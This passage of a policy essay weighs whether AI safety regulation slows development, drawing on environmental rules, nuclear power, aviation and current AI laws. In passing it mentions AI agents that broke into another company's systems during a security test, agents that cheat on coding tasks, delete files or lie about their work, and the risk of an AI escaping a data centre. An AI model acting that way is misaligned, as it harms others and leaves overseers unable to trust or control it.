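In the second year, the savings cover 60% of the cost of complying. From the third year they exceed it, but the factory doesn't make up its earlier losses until the end of the seventh, even ignoring interest. If the savings had stayed at $300,000, the rule would still have caused an innovation, as the weak version predicts, but the factory would have lost money every year.

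The answer also depends on how long the process stays in use. If the factory replaced it after five years, it would have lost $400,000 on the rule, despite three profitable years in a row.

### The objection that firms don't leave profits unclaimed

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in the same issue with *Tightening Environmental Standards*. They relied partly on the familiar objection that companies would already have made any change that pays for itself, and they regarded exceptions as special cases.

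According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, Palmer and her co-authors also reported that Americans spent $102 billion on controlling pollution in 1992, with estimated savings of less than $2 billion. They concluded that a government has to justify environmental rules by their benefits to society, because the rules don't pay for themselves.

Porter and van der Linde think such figures overstate the net cost because they leave out much of what companies gain from innovating. This may be true, but even if the official estimate had missed nine-tenths of the savings, the true total would have been about $20 billion, or a fifth of the spending.

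Their claim about forecasts is better supported. Companies that oppose a rule have a reason to exaggerate its cost, and forecasters often assume that nobody will find a better way to comply. American paper makers predicted that one set of rules would cost them $16.40 a ton, but the actual cost was $4.00 to $5.50. That is a good reason to distrust industry forecasts, but the paper makers still had to spend money to comply.

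Porter and van der Linde also blame the high costs on badly designed laws. This could excuse any bad result, but they name features that people can check in advance. In their view, a good rule leaves the method to industry, encourages continuous improvement and creates as little uncertainty as possible.

The two sides disagree partly because the returns on research are very uneven, as the economist David Popp has argued. Suppose ten companies each spend $1 million looking for a cleaner process. One finds a process that saves it $5 million, and the other nine find nothing. A case study of the successful company would show a gain, even though the ten companies together lost $5 million.

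Economists have also tried to explain why a company would miss a profitable change. Ambec and colleagues describe several models, some of which focus on managers. A manager may put off a good project because its costs come before its savings. A manager may also exaggerate the cost of a new technology to get a larger budget, and a rule that requires the technology can make this harder. In that case, the company gains only if limiting the exaggeration saves it more than it spends on complying.

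Other models assume that companies do maximise their profits but can't keep all the benefits of their research. Suppose two companies could each spend $10 million developing half of a cleaner process. Each half is worth $7 million to the company that develops it and $7 million to the rival that copies it. Neither will start alone, because it would lose $3 million. A rule that makes both do the work leaves each $4 million better off. A minimum standard can also solve a coordination problem between companies, as in Laufer and colleagues' model of a developer and a specialist working on one AI product.

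The best evidence that companies miss such opportunities comes from a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that advised companies on saving electricity. Of the lighting projects they reported, nearly 80% paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not carried them out before joining. But the programme was voluntary, and if companies mainly lack information, a government may be able to provide it without forcing them to act.

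### Whether rules lead to more research

Tests have supported the weak version fairly well. Jaffe and Palmer compared American manufacturing industries' spending on pollution control with their spending on research and development. When an industry's pollution-control costs rose by 1%, its research spending rose by 0.15%. For an industry that spent $100 million on pollution control and $200 million on research, an extra $10 million of control costs would be associated with about $3 million more research spending.

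One study found no significant link between pollution-control spending and the number of successful patent applications. Several later studies that counted only environmental patents found a positive link with regulation. One possible explanation is that rules change what companies invent more than how much they invent. Pollution-control spending is also a crude measure of how strict a rule is, because an old factory may spend a lot even under a mild rule.

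Research on reducing pollution can also displace other work. Wayne Gray and Ronald Shadbegian found that stricter air and water rules tended to shift investment at American paper mills from raising productivity to reducing pollution. Porter and van der Linde had answered this worry by arguing that companies had hardly explored environmental improvements, so the first investments would bring high returns. That may be true of some industries, but the paper mill study is evidence against it as a general rule.

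Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, tested the narrow version by comparing private spending on environmental research in 14 countries between 1990 and 2015 with how strict their policies were. Taxes and tradable permits, which put a price on pollution, were associated with more research. A one-point rise in the 0-to-6 index of these policies was associated with about 38% more spending. Emission limits and technical standards had no significant effect.

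This is probably because a company that pays for each tonne of pollution saves money with every further cut, while one that has met a fixed limit gains nothing by cutting more. But Herzer had only 176 observations, and his sample leaves out the United States, Germany and Japan. The five earlier studies he found disagree with one another, and in some, fixed standards were linked to more green patents than taxes were. Herzer attributes this to their use of an older index that mixed taxes with subsidies. His result modestly favours the narrow version, but the question is still open.

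### Whether the research pays for the rule

The strong version has weaker support. In 2012 Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson published one of the largest tests, using about 1.2 million observations of American factories between 1972 and 1993. Counties with dirty air had to apply stricter rules, so the economists could compare polluting factories there with factories elsewhere. The stricter rules were associated with a fall of about 2.6% in the productivity of surviving polluting factories. After correcting for price rises and factory closures, the economists put the fall at 4.8%, which cost about $21 billion a year.

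This is strong evidence against the strong version, at least for the American air-quality rules of that period. A 5% productivity loss isn't crippling, but it also counts against the extreme form of the low-drag premise.

Another study, by Paul Lanoie and colleagues, used a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialised countries to test whether regulation leads to innovation and whether that innovation improves business performance. Companies that considered their environmental rules strict innovated more, and this innovation improved their performance. But the rules also hurt performance directly, and that effect was larger. The results support the weak version and contradict the strong one. They also suggest that a rule's net cost is lower than its direct cost, because innovation recovers part of it.

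The effect of regulation on productivity may change over time. In an earlier study of 17 manufacturing industries in Quebec, Lanoie and colleagues found that productivity fell in the first year after rules became stricter. It recovered slightly in the second year, and the gains in the third and fourth more than made up for the loss. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation and international competitiveness* (Fabrizi, Gentile and colleagues, 2024) points out that this happened only in the less polluting industries. The heavy polluters, which the rules presumably affected most, became less productive in the long run.

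Fabrizi and colleagues' own study is more favourable. Using data on OECD countries from 1990 to 2020, they found that stricter environmental policy increased innovation and exports, with a larger effect in more polluting countries. They regard this as support for the weak and strong versions. However, a country's exports can grow because its economy shifts towards cleaner industries, even if the companies that must comply lose money.

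Results for a whole industry can hide losers in the same way. The OECD's *Productivity growth, environmental policies and the Porter Hypothesis* summarises a study by Silvia Albrizio, Tomasz Koźluk and Vera Zipperer of ten manufacturing industries in 17 countries between 1990 and 2009, and of individual firms in 11 countries between 2000 and 2009.

Stricter policy raised productivity growth in the industries with the most advanced technology. The estimated effect was proportional to 0.12 − 0.15 × *g*, where *g* measures how far an industry was behind the world leader. The effect was largest for the leader and fell to zero when *g* reached 0.8. Industries further behind had no significant loss in productivity growth.

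The firms did worse than the industries. Only the most productive fifth gained, and the least productive half lost. Albrizio and her co-authors think the difference arose because weak firms closed. Suppose one factory makes ten units per worker and another of the same size makes four. If the weaker one closes, the industry's average rises from seven to ten without any innovation.

The gains may also be brief. *How Can Environmental Regulation Impact Markets and Trade Patterns?* (Farber, Downing and Taylor, 2021) reports that an earlier version of the research found a short-term rise in productivity but no overall long-term effect. The study thus gives the strong version limited support, for leading firms and industries. It also supports the narrow version, since taxes and permits harmed productivity less than fixed standards did.

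Abiri, by contrast, writes that a meta-analysis combining the results of 58 studies confirmed that environmental regulations "consistently drive innovation rather than suppress it". His source, Cohen and Tubb's *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (2018), doesn't support that description.

Cohen and Tubb analyzed more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications of how regulation affects productivity and competitiveness, so their analysis doesn't measure whether regulation drives innovation. Some estimates are positive and others negative, and the most likely result is no statistically significant effect.

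Cohen and Tubb consider their findings consistent with the strong version. They found that positive effects were more likely for whole countries, states and regions than for single firms or industries. Farber and colleagues add that, in a group of 17 studies, flexible rules were more likely to have positive effects than prescriptive ones.

Their analysis also gives Abiri some support against the low-drag premise. An insignificant result can mean that an effect is small or that the data are too poor to detect it. But if environmental rules usually crippled companies, most results should have been clearly negative. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which Abiri also cites, similarly found that rules can lead to cleaner technology and that their effects on competitiveness are generally small. But the review concluded that the benefits of the new technology were probably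 too small to repay the companies that had to comply. It therefore supports the weak version but not the strong one.

### Whether California's mandate produced Tesla

Abiri's main example is California's zero-emission vehicle mandate. He argues that it started the electric vehicle revolution and that Tesla "emerged directly from this regulatory environment".

California's 1990 mandate required the largest carmakers to make 2% of the cars they sold in the state emission-free by 1998, and 10% by 2003. The carmakers objected that the technology wasn't ready, and in 1996 regulators dropped the targets for the years before 2003. General Motors leased about a thousand electric cars to customers, then took them back and destroyed most of them. By the time two engineers founded Tesla in 2003, the state had weakened the mandate further. So the original rule led established companies to build electric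 cars, but they didn't continue.

The mandate helped Tesla more once it had cars to sell. A carmaker that sold too few electric cars could comply by buying credits from one that sold more than it had to. In the first quarter of 2013, Tesla earned $68 million from these credits and reported its first quarterly profit, of $11 million. In 2020, its first profitable year, it made a profit of $721 million and received $1.58 billion for credits of all kinds, including federal and European ones. Without the credits, it would have lost money in both periods.

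Tesla also had other help. The federal government lent it $465 million in 2010 and gave buyers of electric cars a tax credit of up to $7,500. Its first car used lithium-ion cells of a type developed for laptops, and private investors covered years of losses. Nobody can say exactly how Tesla would have done without the mandate, but the mandate's credits may well have kept it in business. Abiri is right that the mandate mattered, but "emerged directly" goes too far, because the same mandate applied to every large carmaker in California and none of them achieved what Tesla did.

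The case also fits the strong version less well than it first appears to. Much of Tesla's credit income came from other carmakers, so the rule made them pay a competitor. A country may be glad to have Tesla even if its older companies lost money. That is a reasonable argument for the mandate, but it doesn't show that the companies that had to change got their money back. Abiri also notes that Tesla is worth more than the next nine carmakers combined, but this reflects what investors expect from the company, including in self-driving cars and robots, rather than what the mandate saved or earned.

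### What carries over to AI

The weak version probably applies to AI. Pollution limits created a market for equipment that cleans factory smoke, and a law requiring safety tests should likewise create demand for better tests. More people would work on measuring what models can do, protecting them from theft and monitoring AI agents. This research could make AI safer even if it saved developers no time.

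The strong version is harder to apply to AI because it depends on the idea that pollution is waste. A model's ability to help someone design a weapon comes from the same knowledge of chemistry or biology that makes the model useful to honest customers, and isn't wasted material that the developer could recover. Making the model refuse dangerous requests takes work and may also make it refuse some harmless ones.

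Some AI failures are more like waste. A fault in training can ruin weeks of computing, and an agent that cheats on a programming task produces code that somebody has to repair. A rule that made developers look for such problems might save them time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate more highly, is an encouraging example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, and it helped to turn language models into popular products. But no law required it, so it shows that safety research can improve a product, but not whether regulation would lead to more of that research.

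Regulation can lead to better safety tools without speeding up development. Suppose a law requires tests that take one researcher ten months for each model. The developer writes software that automates most of the tests, which cuts the work to four months. The law has caused a real innovation, but the developer still spends four months more on each model than it would have without the law, plus the time it took to write the software. It gains only if the tests also help with other work, for instance by revealing a training fault early enough to save five months of repairs.

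Abiri gives one measured example of AI governance saving time. IBM reports that after it adopted cross-industry standards for recording where data comes from, it cleared outside data for use in 58% less time and its own data in 62% less. This resembles the savings in Porter and van der Linde's factories, since better records removed repeated work. But IBM sells AI governance software, so it benefits from reporting a success. Clearing data is also only one step in building a model, and the figures don't measure how much sooner any model was finished.

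Safety research could displace more of an AI developer's other work than pollution control did in the paper mills. A profitable factory can borrow money to reduce pollution and modernise at the same time. A frontier developer can borrow too, but experienced researchers and advanced chips are scarce. Less work would be displaced if a law created work for outside testers whom the developer would not otherwise have hired.

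Timing is another difficulty, because the Quebec industries that gained from stricter rules took three or four years to do so, and frontier developers replace their models much faster than that. Developers are therefore more likely to recover the cost of a testing system they can reuse on later models than the cost of a fix that works for only one. A law that keeps its requirements stable gives them more reason to build such a system.

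The policies with the best record in environmental research are also hard to apply to AI. A government can measure a factory's emissions and tax each tonne, but nobody can measure the risk that a model will cause a catastrophe in the same way. Liability law comes closest to such a tax, but a developer pays only after the harm has happened, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth.

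Porter and van der Linde's point about forecasts applies better to AI. Most estimates of the cost of AI rules assume that developers will keep testing models roughly as they do now. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and they can also use it to automate safety tests. The cost of a given test should therefore fall, as the paper makers' costs did. Total spending on testing could still rise, because more capable models may need tests for dangers that earlier models didn't pose.

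## Accidents, public trust and security

A rule that slows AI developers this year may still leave the technology further ahead in ten years. It might prevent an accident that would have led to much harsher rules, make customers more willing to use AI, or stop a rival from stealing a model. These benefits depend on what voters, customers and thieves would have done without the rule, which is hard to measure. Unlike the benefits predicted by the Porter hypothesis, they don't require developers to invent anything.

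### The price of preventing a backlash

Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that governments overreact after a catastrophe, so small regulations now could prevent bigger ones later. He thinks even a minor disaster might provoke this reaction, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon that sickens a handful of people. The resulting panic could affect AI the way the September 2001 attacks affected aviation. He concludes that safety rules would probably be worth it if they halved the chance of a near-term catastrophe and added 1% to the cost of training.

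This argument compares a small, certain delay with a large, uncertain one. Suppose a rule delays development by *d* months and reduces the chance of a serious accident from *p* to *q*. If an accident would lead to an average slowdown of *L* months, the rule saves time when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *d*

The rule breaks even when *L* equals *d*/(*p* − *q*).

For example, a rule that slows development by 1% for five years delays it by 0.6 months. If the rule cuts the chance of an accident in that period from 10% to 5%, it breaks even when an accident would delay the industry by 12 months. If an accident would delay the industry by two years, the rule prevents 1.2 months of delay on average, a net gain of 0.6 months. The table shows how much the result depends on the assumptions.

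| Slowdown over five years | Chance of an accident | Backlash needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (0.6 months) | Falls from 10% to 5% | 1 year |
| 1% (0.6 months) | Falls from 2% to 1% | 5 years |
| 5% (3 months) | Falls from 10% to 5% | 5 years |
| 5% (3 months) | Falls from 2% to 1% | 25 years |

Alexander's 1% is a share of training costs, and the delay could be larger if Krishnan is right about friction inside companies. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the other numbers either. *L* is an average over all serious accidents, including those that governments don't respond to. If only half of all serious accidents led to new rules, those rules would have to cause twice the delay shown in the table.

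An accident can also cause a backlash far from where it happened. A law that covers only American developers can't prevent an accident at a foreign one, so it may reduce the risk of a backlash less than it reduces the risk of an accident at the companies it covers.

Krishnan cites finance and aviation as examples of regulation that keeps growing, but they also support Alexander, because in both cases the growth followed a disaster. The two writers differ over whether early rules would reduce later ones. If a government already has an AI regulator when an accident happens, it can easily give that regulator more power, and the backlash could be worse than without the early rules.

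The calculation counts only speed. Someone who also cares about the victims of an accident would accept a rule that loses some time overall.

### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Many people blame the accident, and the regulation that followed, for the decline of nuclear power in the United States.

*Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports that reactors already under construction at the time of the accident and finished after it had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. The figures come from a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, which used "overnight" costs (construction costs without interest).

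In *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected that the original study left out interest and accused it of cherry-picking data. Including interest would make the harm from delay look even greater, because a company that takes twice as long to build a plant also pays interest for longer.

The new rules were expensive partly because they applied to half-built plants. The Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) gives the example of a pipe that has to pass through a beam. Engineers can easily allow for this when they design the beam. Once the beam is in place, workers may have to cut a hole in it, or engineers may have to redesign the whole piping system while other crews wait. A nuclear site could employ 5,000 construction workers, so these delays were very expensive.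 For a new plant, the safety changes after the accident added only an estimated 10% to labour costs and 15% to material costs.

However, costs had been rising long before the accident. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report of a 15–20% increase between March 1967 and March 1968. According to the Cato Institute, costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors that started construction from 1967 onwards and were finished before the accident. The 2.8-fold difference therefore exaggerates the effect of Three Mile Island, because plants finished after 1979 had generally started later, and later plants were becoming more expensive anyway.

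Growth in electricity use also slowed after the oil shocks of the 1970s, from about 7% a year to around 3%, which left utilities with more power stations than they needed. Interest rates reached about 20% around 1980. Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, conclude that these and other problems did more than the accident to prevent new orders. They found that about 40% of all cancelled American reactors were cancelled before 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

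Safety rules explain part of the earlier rise in costs. Pielke notes that the number of federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. According to a 1980 study cited by the Institute for Progress, regulation increased the cost of a nuclear plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s.

A more recent study gives a smaller share for a later period. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision. Regulation contributed to these costs, but the study gives no figure for how much.

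It does estimate the effect of regulation on the cost of the containment building, the part of the plant designed to keep radioactive material inside after an accident. Between 1976 and 2017, about 30% of the increase in the building's cost came from safety inspections and similar interruptions to the work. The full effect of safety rules was probably larger, because engineers also made the walls thicker, partly for safety. The Institute for Progress applies the 30% to the cost of whole plants, but the containment building made up only 3–4% of that cost in 1976 and 1987, so the figure doesn't measure how much regulation added to the cost of nuclear plants in general.

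Poor management also raised costs. A survey cited by Eash-Gates and colleagues found that construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or too many crews were working in the same place. Changing rules caused some of this confusion, but a well-run site could limit it. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* reports that one Florida reactor, finished after the accident, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt. Pielke's figures for other plants of that period go up to nearly $11,000.

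Supporters of early safety rules can argue that preventing the accident would have saved the industry years of rebuilding and public distrust. Opponents can reply that nuclear power was already in trouble as regulation grew, and that a nearly sevenfold increase in guides didn't prevent the accident. This objection is serious because the supporters' argument works only if early rules greatly reduce the risk. But the number of guides is a poor measure of safety. The Institute for Progress reports that early requirements often overlooked critical dangers such as earthquakes, and that experts had badly underestimated the chance of a meltdown.

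Part of the slowdown after an accident can be justified. Koomey and Hultman argue that some tightening of regulation was justified after Three Mile Island because the accident had revealed real dangers. If a rule prevents such an accident, the government may not learn that it needs stricter rules.

The 2011 Fukushima disaster is better evidence for the accident argument. Navigating AI Risks' *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter article about American AI policy, cites an independent commission's finding that the causes were foreseeable and that the plant's operator had failed to meet basic safety requirements. Enforcing those requirements would have taken some time and money, but Japan essentially stopped building reactors after the disaster. South Korea cancelled plans for new ones, though a later president reversed that decision.

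Rule changes during construction were one of the problems that hurt nuclear power. A reactor often took ten years or more to build, so the rules could change several times before it was finished. AI developers are less exposed to this problem because they train a model in months, and a new safety requirement would usually affect fewer unfinished projects. A government frightened by an accident could still order them to stop training altogether.

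### Aviation

Commercial aviation has grown under strict safety rules. Airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019, while the risk of dying in a crash fell sharply.

Some of those rules came from a backlash. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and two years later Congress created a powerful federal aviation agency. Air travel then expanded faster than ever. So stricter rules after an accident don't always slow an industry down. Here, better air traffic control probably helped the industry by allowing more aircraft to fly safely. If AI followed the same pattern, *L* would be close to zero or negative, and the accident argument would fail because the backlash would do no harm.

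Weak oversight has also caused long delays in aviation. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. They had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. A more careful review would have taken time, but probably far less than 20 months. Passengers kept flying on other aircraft, so the delay hurt Boeing much more than the rest of the industry.

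Navigating AI Risks mentions Concorde as another warning. The supersonic airliner had flown for more than 20 years without a death before a crash in 2000. Its operators retired it in 2003, partly because ticket sales were low. But Concorde was also expensive to run, and demand for air travel fell after the September 2001 attacks.

Aviation's growth is weaker evidence about development speed. Jet engines made flying cheaper, and so did the United States when it stopped controlling fares and routes in 1978 but kept its safety rules. Passenger numbers also measure adoption rather than how quickly the technology develops. Airliners have become much safer and more efficient since the 1960s, but they fly no faster, and Boeing still sells versions of the 737, which first flew in 1967. Strict certification may have discouraged new designs. Fuel costs are another likely reason, since flying faster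 burns more fuel, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### The response to AI incidents in 2026

Serious AI incidents in 2026 led to demands for stricter rules. In July, a developer disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's computer systems during a security test. Within days, a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*.

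A bill introduced by Representatives Lieu and Moran would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

By September, senators from both parties were demanding information from the developer (ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) describes a hearing at the end of that month. The Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, suggested that companies should have to pay for any damage their AI causes. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, asked Congress to consider strict liability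 when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that victims wouldn't have to prove the company was careless. The head of Apollo Research recommended independent evaluations throughout a model's development.

These demands are evidence that accidents create pressure for regulation, but not yet that the resulting rules cause a long slowdown, because a bill and a hearing don't slow developers down. The proposals were also fairly narrow. Keeping an off switch ready should cost a developer little, though a shutdown order could be very expensive.

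Even at that hearing, some senators worried about going too far. Gary Peters, a Democrat, warned that slowing development could put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, said China would not pause if America did. Competition with China may therefore weaken a backlash against AI more than it would have weakened one against nuclear power, though this is much less certain if an accident kills many people.

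### Whether assurance makes people use AI

Safety rules could also speed up adoption by making customers more confident. A hospital may hesitate to buy an AI system because it can't tell whether the system is reliable. If a law required independent tests, the hospital could rely on the results instead of running its own tests or waiting for other hospitals to try the system first. The extra sales could then help developers pay for new models, as in Carvão's flywheel.

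The newsletter Navigating AI Risks gives an example from the credit card industry. In the 1970s Congress limited how much cardholders could lose to fraud. People trusted the cards more, and the payment networks, which now had to bear the losses, began using neural networks to detect suspicious purchases, one of the technology's first commercial uses. The mechanism is plausible, but the newsletter doesn't estimate how quickly cards would have spread without the law. The law also protected customers' money directly, whereas a rule that only requires a developer to publish a safety policy gives customers much less reason to change their behaviour.

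The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a study published in 2025. About 70% thought AI regulation was necessary, and most said they would be more willing to trust AI if it had safeguards such as human oversight and independent checks.

But the same survey shows that stated trust is a poor guide to use. Only 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI, while 66% used it regularly. In countries also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen even though use had risen. People evidently use AI they don't fully trust when it is convenient and mistakes don't matter much. Trust may matter more for decisions about health or money, so assurance could still increase adoption there.

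Figures on actual use are better evidence, but they don't isolate the effect of regulation. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found that 20% of European businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share ranged from about 5% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The same AI Act applied in both, so other differences between countries, such as wealth and digital skills, probably matter much more. The comparison can't show whether the Act helped or hurt adoption overall, especially since its requirements for high-risk systems had not taken effect.

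Chinese people's enthusiasm for AI isn't good evidence for the effect of regulation either. Navigating AI Risks cites a survey in which 78% of Chinese respondents, but only 35% of Americans, agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. China has stricter rules, but respondents answered before its rules on generative AI took effect in 2023.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects AI companies to gain customers if they move resources from capabilities to safety. He made this prediction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post about the July 2026 letter in which AI workers asked for ways to pace the technology. He may be right, since an agent that deletes files or lies about its work is a bad product. But he offers no sales data. And if safer products sell better, companies already have a reason to make them without a law.

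A good way to test whether safety regulation speeds up adoption would be to offer the same AI tool to similar hospitals, give a randomly chosen half an independent safety certificate for it, and compare how much each group used it. If use barely differed, the adoption argument would be weak, at least for hospitals. Without such evidence, the argument is a reasonable guess. Rules that place duties on users, like Colorado's, could easily slow adoption.

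### Protecting models from theft

The security argument is more about a country's lead over its rivals than about how fast it develops AI. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. A law that prevents this theft stops a rival from catching up cheaply, though it doesn't help the developer build its next model any faster.

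Alexander argues that safety rules may enlarge the American lead, because secure data centres make it harder for a dangerous AI to escape and for Chinese spies to get in. He wrote in 2025 that no AI law yet passed was stricter on cybersecurity than California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights. Safety advocates also want advanced chips to carry location tags, which would help governments monitor an international agreement on AI and make it harder to smuggle American chips into China.

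Suppose an American developer leads its Chinese rival by eight months, and the rival has a 20% chance of stealing its best model and closing the gap. A security law that cut this chance to 10% would protect 0.8 months of the lead on average. The law would help as long as it delayed the developer by less than that.

Krishnan replies in Strange Loop Canon that laboratories already spend a lot on security because their model weights are worth billions of dollars. He agrees that protection could be stronger, but says this would help America's lead only if Chinese progress depended on stolen weights or industrial espionage. He thinks it clearly doesn't.

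His point about incentives is only partly right. A developer has good reason to protect its profits, but the United States could lose much more than the developer if China stole a model with military uses. Companies may therefore spend less on security than the country would want, for the same reason they may spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders.

His point about Chinese progress is more damaging to Alexander's argument. If Chinese developers make most of their advances themselves, better security protects only a small part of the lead. They can also learn from the published research and public products of American companies, and securing the weights doesn't prevent that. But important thefts could still happen, even though there have been none so far, because a model that could do much of the work of AI research would be far more tempting to steal.

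SB 53 may do little to prevent theft, because a developer can describe its security without improving it. A law that required strong protection would do more, but it could also slow research by limiting who may use the weights and how. Alexander leaves out this delay when he counts security as an advantage. The benefit of a modest requirement could still outweigh the delay, but neither he nor Krishnan measures how often thefts would happen or how much delay stricter security would cause.

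## Rule designs that cost more or less time

A rule that requires a developer to describe its security can be met in a few days, but one that requires it to rebuild that security could take months. Legislators have a similar choice for most safety aims, and nearly every design that saves developers time sacrifices some other benefit.

### Outcomes or methods

A law can require a result and let developers decide how to reach it, or it can prescribe the method. The first approach spares developers work that doesn't suit their models and lets them switch to a faster test when someone invents one. The version of New York's frontier AI law that legislators passed in June 2025 took the first approach. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, explains that it required developers to adopt "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster but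 let them choose which ones. He argues that broad wording has advantages in AI because nobody yet knows which precautions work best.

If a rule requires "appropriate" safeguards, a developer can't be sure it has complied until a court or regulator agrees, so it may test more than it needs to. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) raises a similar problem with proposals to make laboratories evaluate a model before using it to build a successor, asking who would set the criteria and who would decide that the model was safe enough. Prescribing a test would settle both questions, but the test may be out of date within a year.

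One compromise is to treat any developer that follows a named standard as complying, while letting others prove that their own method is as good. This gives cautious companies certainty without stopping inventive ones from using new methods, although many developers would probably follow the standard even after better methods appeared.

A shared method can also save time. IBM, for example, reported that using shared standards cut its data-clearance time by 58% and 62%. But IBM adopted those standards voluntarily. Companies do that when they expect to gain, so the figures don't show what would happen if a law imposed a standard on companies that expected to lose.

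### Size thresholds

A threshold spares small firms the fixed costs that hurt them most, but legislators have to decide what to measure. Computing power is convenient because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. But training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes a quarter of that, and a law with a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover the new model.

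Critics made this complaint about SB 1047, a stricter California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), they also feared that its threshold would eventually cover routine models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) separately proposes regulating the large companies that build the most powerful systems, whatever the size of each model, as American law often does in finance and insurance.

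A threshold based on company revenue also has a gap, because it misses a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing. A threshold based on spending avoids this. SB 1047 and the early New York bill covered only companies that spent more than $100 million on training, and Salib notes that a start-up with that much money can probably afford to write a safety plan and follow it.

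Regulators could also have the power to add companies or models later. The EU's AI Office can designate a model below the usual threshold as posing a systemic risk. An early draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general propose adding smaller developers, which would have required a new law, but legislators dropped the idea, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. Such a power keeps a law up to date, but developers below the threshold can't be sure they will stay exempt.

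### Disclosure, approval and deadlines

A disclosure rule lets a developer publish its test results and release the model on the same day, while an approval rule makes it wait for a regulator. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 partly for avoiding that wait. The foundation thinks the law leaves room for experimentation while giving the state the information it needs to deal with risks as they emerge.

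In return, the state gives up the power to stop a dangerous release. The law firm Akerman compares Illinois's new law to American securities law, under which companies must publish information and investors judge it. Akerman calls this approach "buyer beware". But an investor who dislikes what a company discloses can refuse to buy its shares, while the victims of a biological weapon designed with an AI model may never have used the model. Disclosure protects them only if someone else, such as a journalist or a legislature, acts on it.

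Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger notify the government and can usually go ahead after 30 days unless officials ask for more information. A similar AI law would delay most products by no more than 30 days, or not at all if the developer could notify officials while still building the product. But officials would have only 30 days to notice that a model was dangerous.

Where a law requires approval, a deadline works only if the regulator has enough staff and a reason to meet it, as the American drug-review fees showed. Legislators also have to decide what happens when the regulator is late. If the model counts as approved, the developer knows its longest possible wait, but an overworked regulator may let an unexamined model through. If the application counts as refused, the public is safer, but the deadline no longer protects the developer from delay. Refunding the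 developer's fee would penalise the regulator but leave the application undecided.

### Outside auditors

A government that can't hire enough AI experts could require developers to pay outside auditors. Several audit firms can work at once, so developers should wait less than they would for a single government office. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares these auditors to the accounting firms that check companies' finances. But CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues in *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025) that mandatory audits add inflexible costs without making models safer.

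Auditors have a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, in an experiment published in 2013. Under the usual system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their work, the auditors reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less. An AI law could copy this system without slowing development much, although developers could no longer choose auditors who already know their models.

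The timing of an audit affects delay more than its price does. A yearly check on whether a developer follows its own safety policy needn't hold up any release, but if every model must be audited before release, each release has to wait for the auditor. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, calls for outside evaluation of the most advanced ones. CSIS notes that the code excuses a developer whose model is similar to one already considered safe, or who can't find qualified evaluators. Excusing similar models saves time where there is least to learn. Excusing developers when evaluators are scarce is riskier, because models go unchecked when many companies are releasing them.

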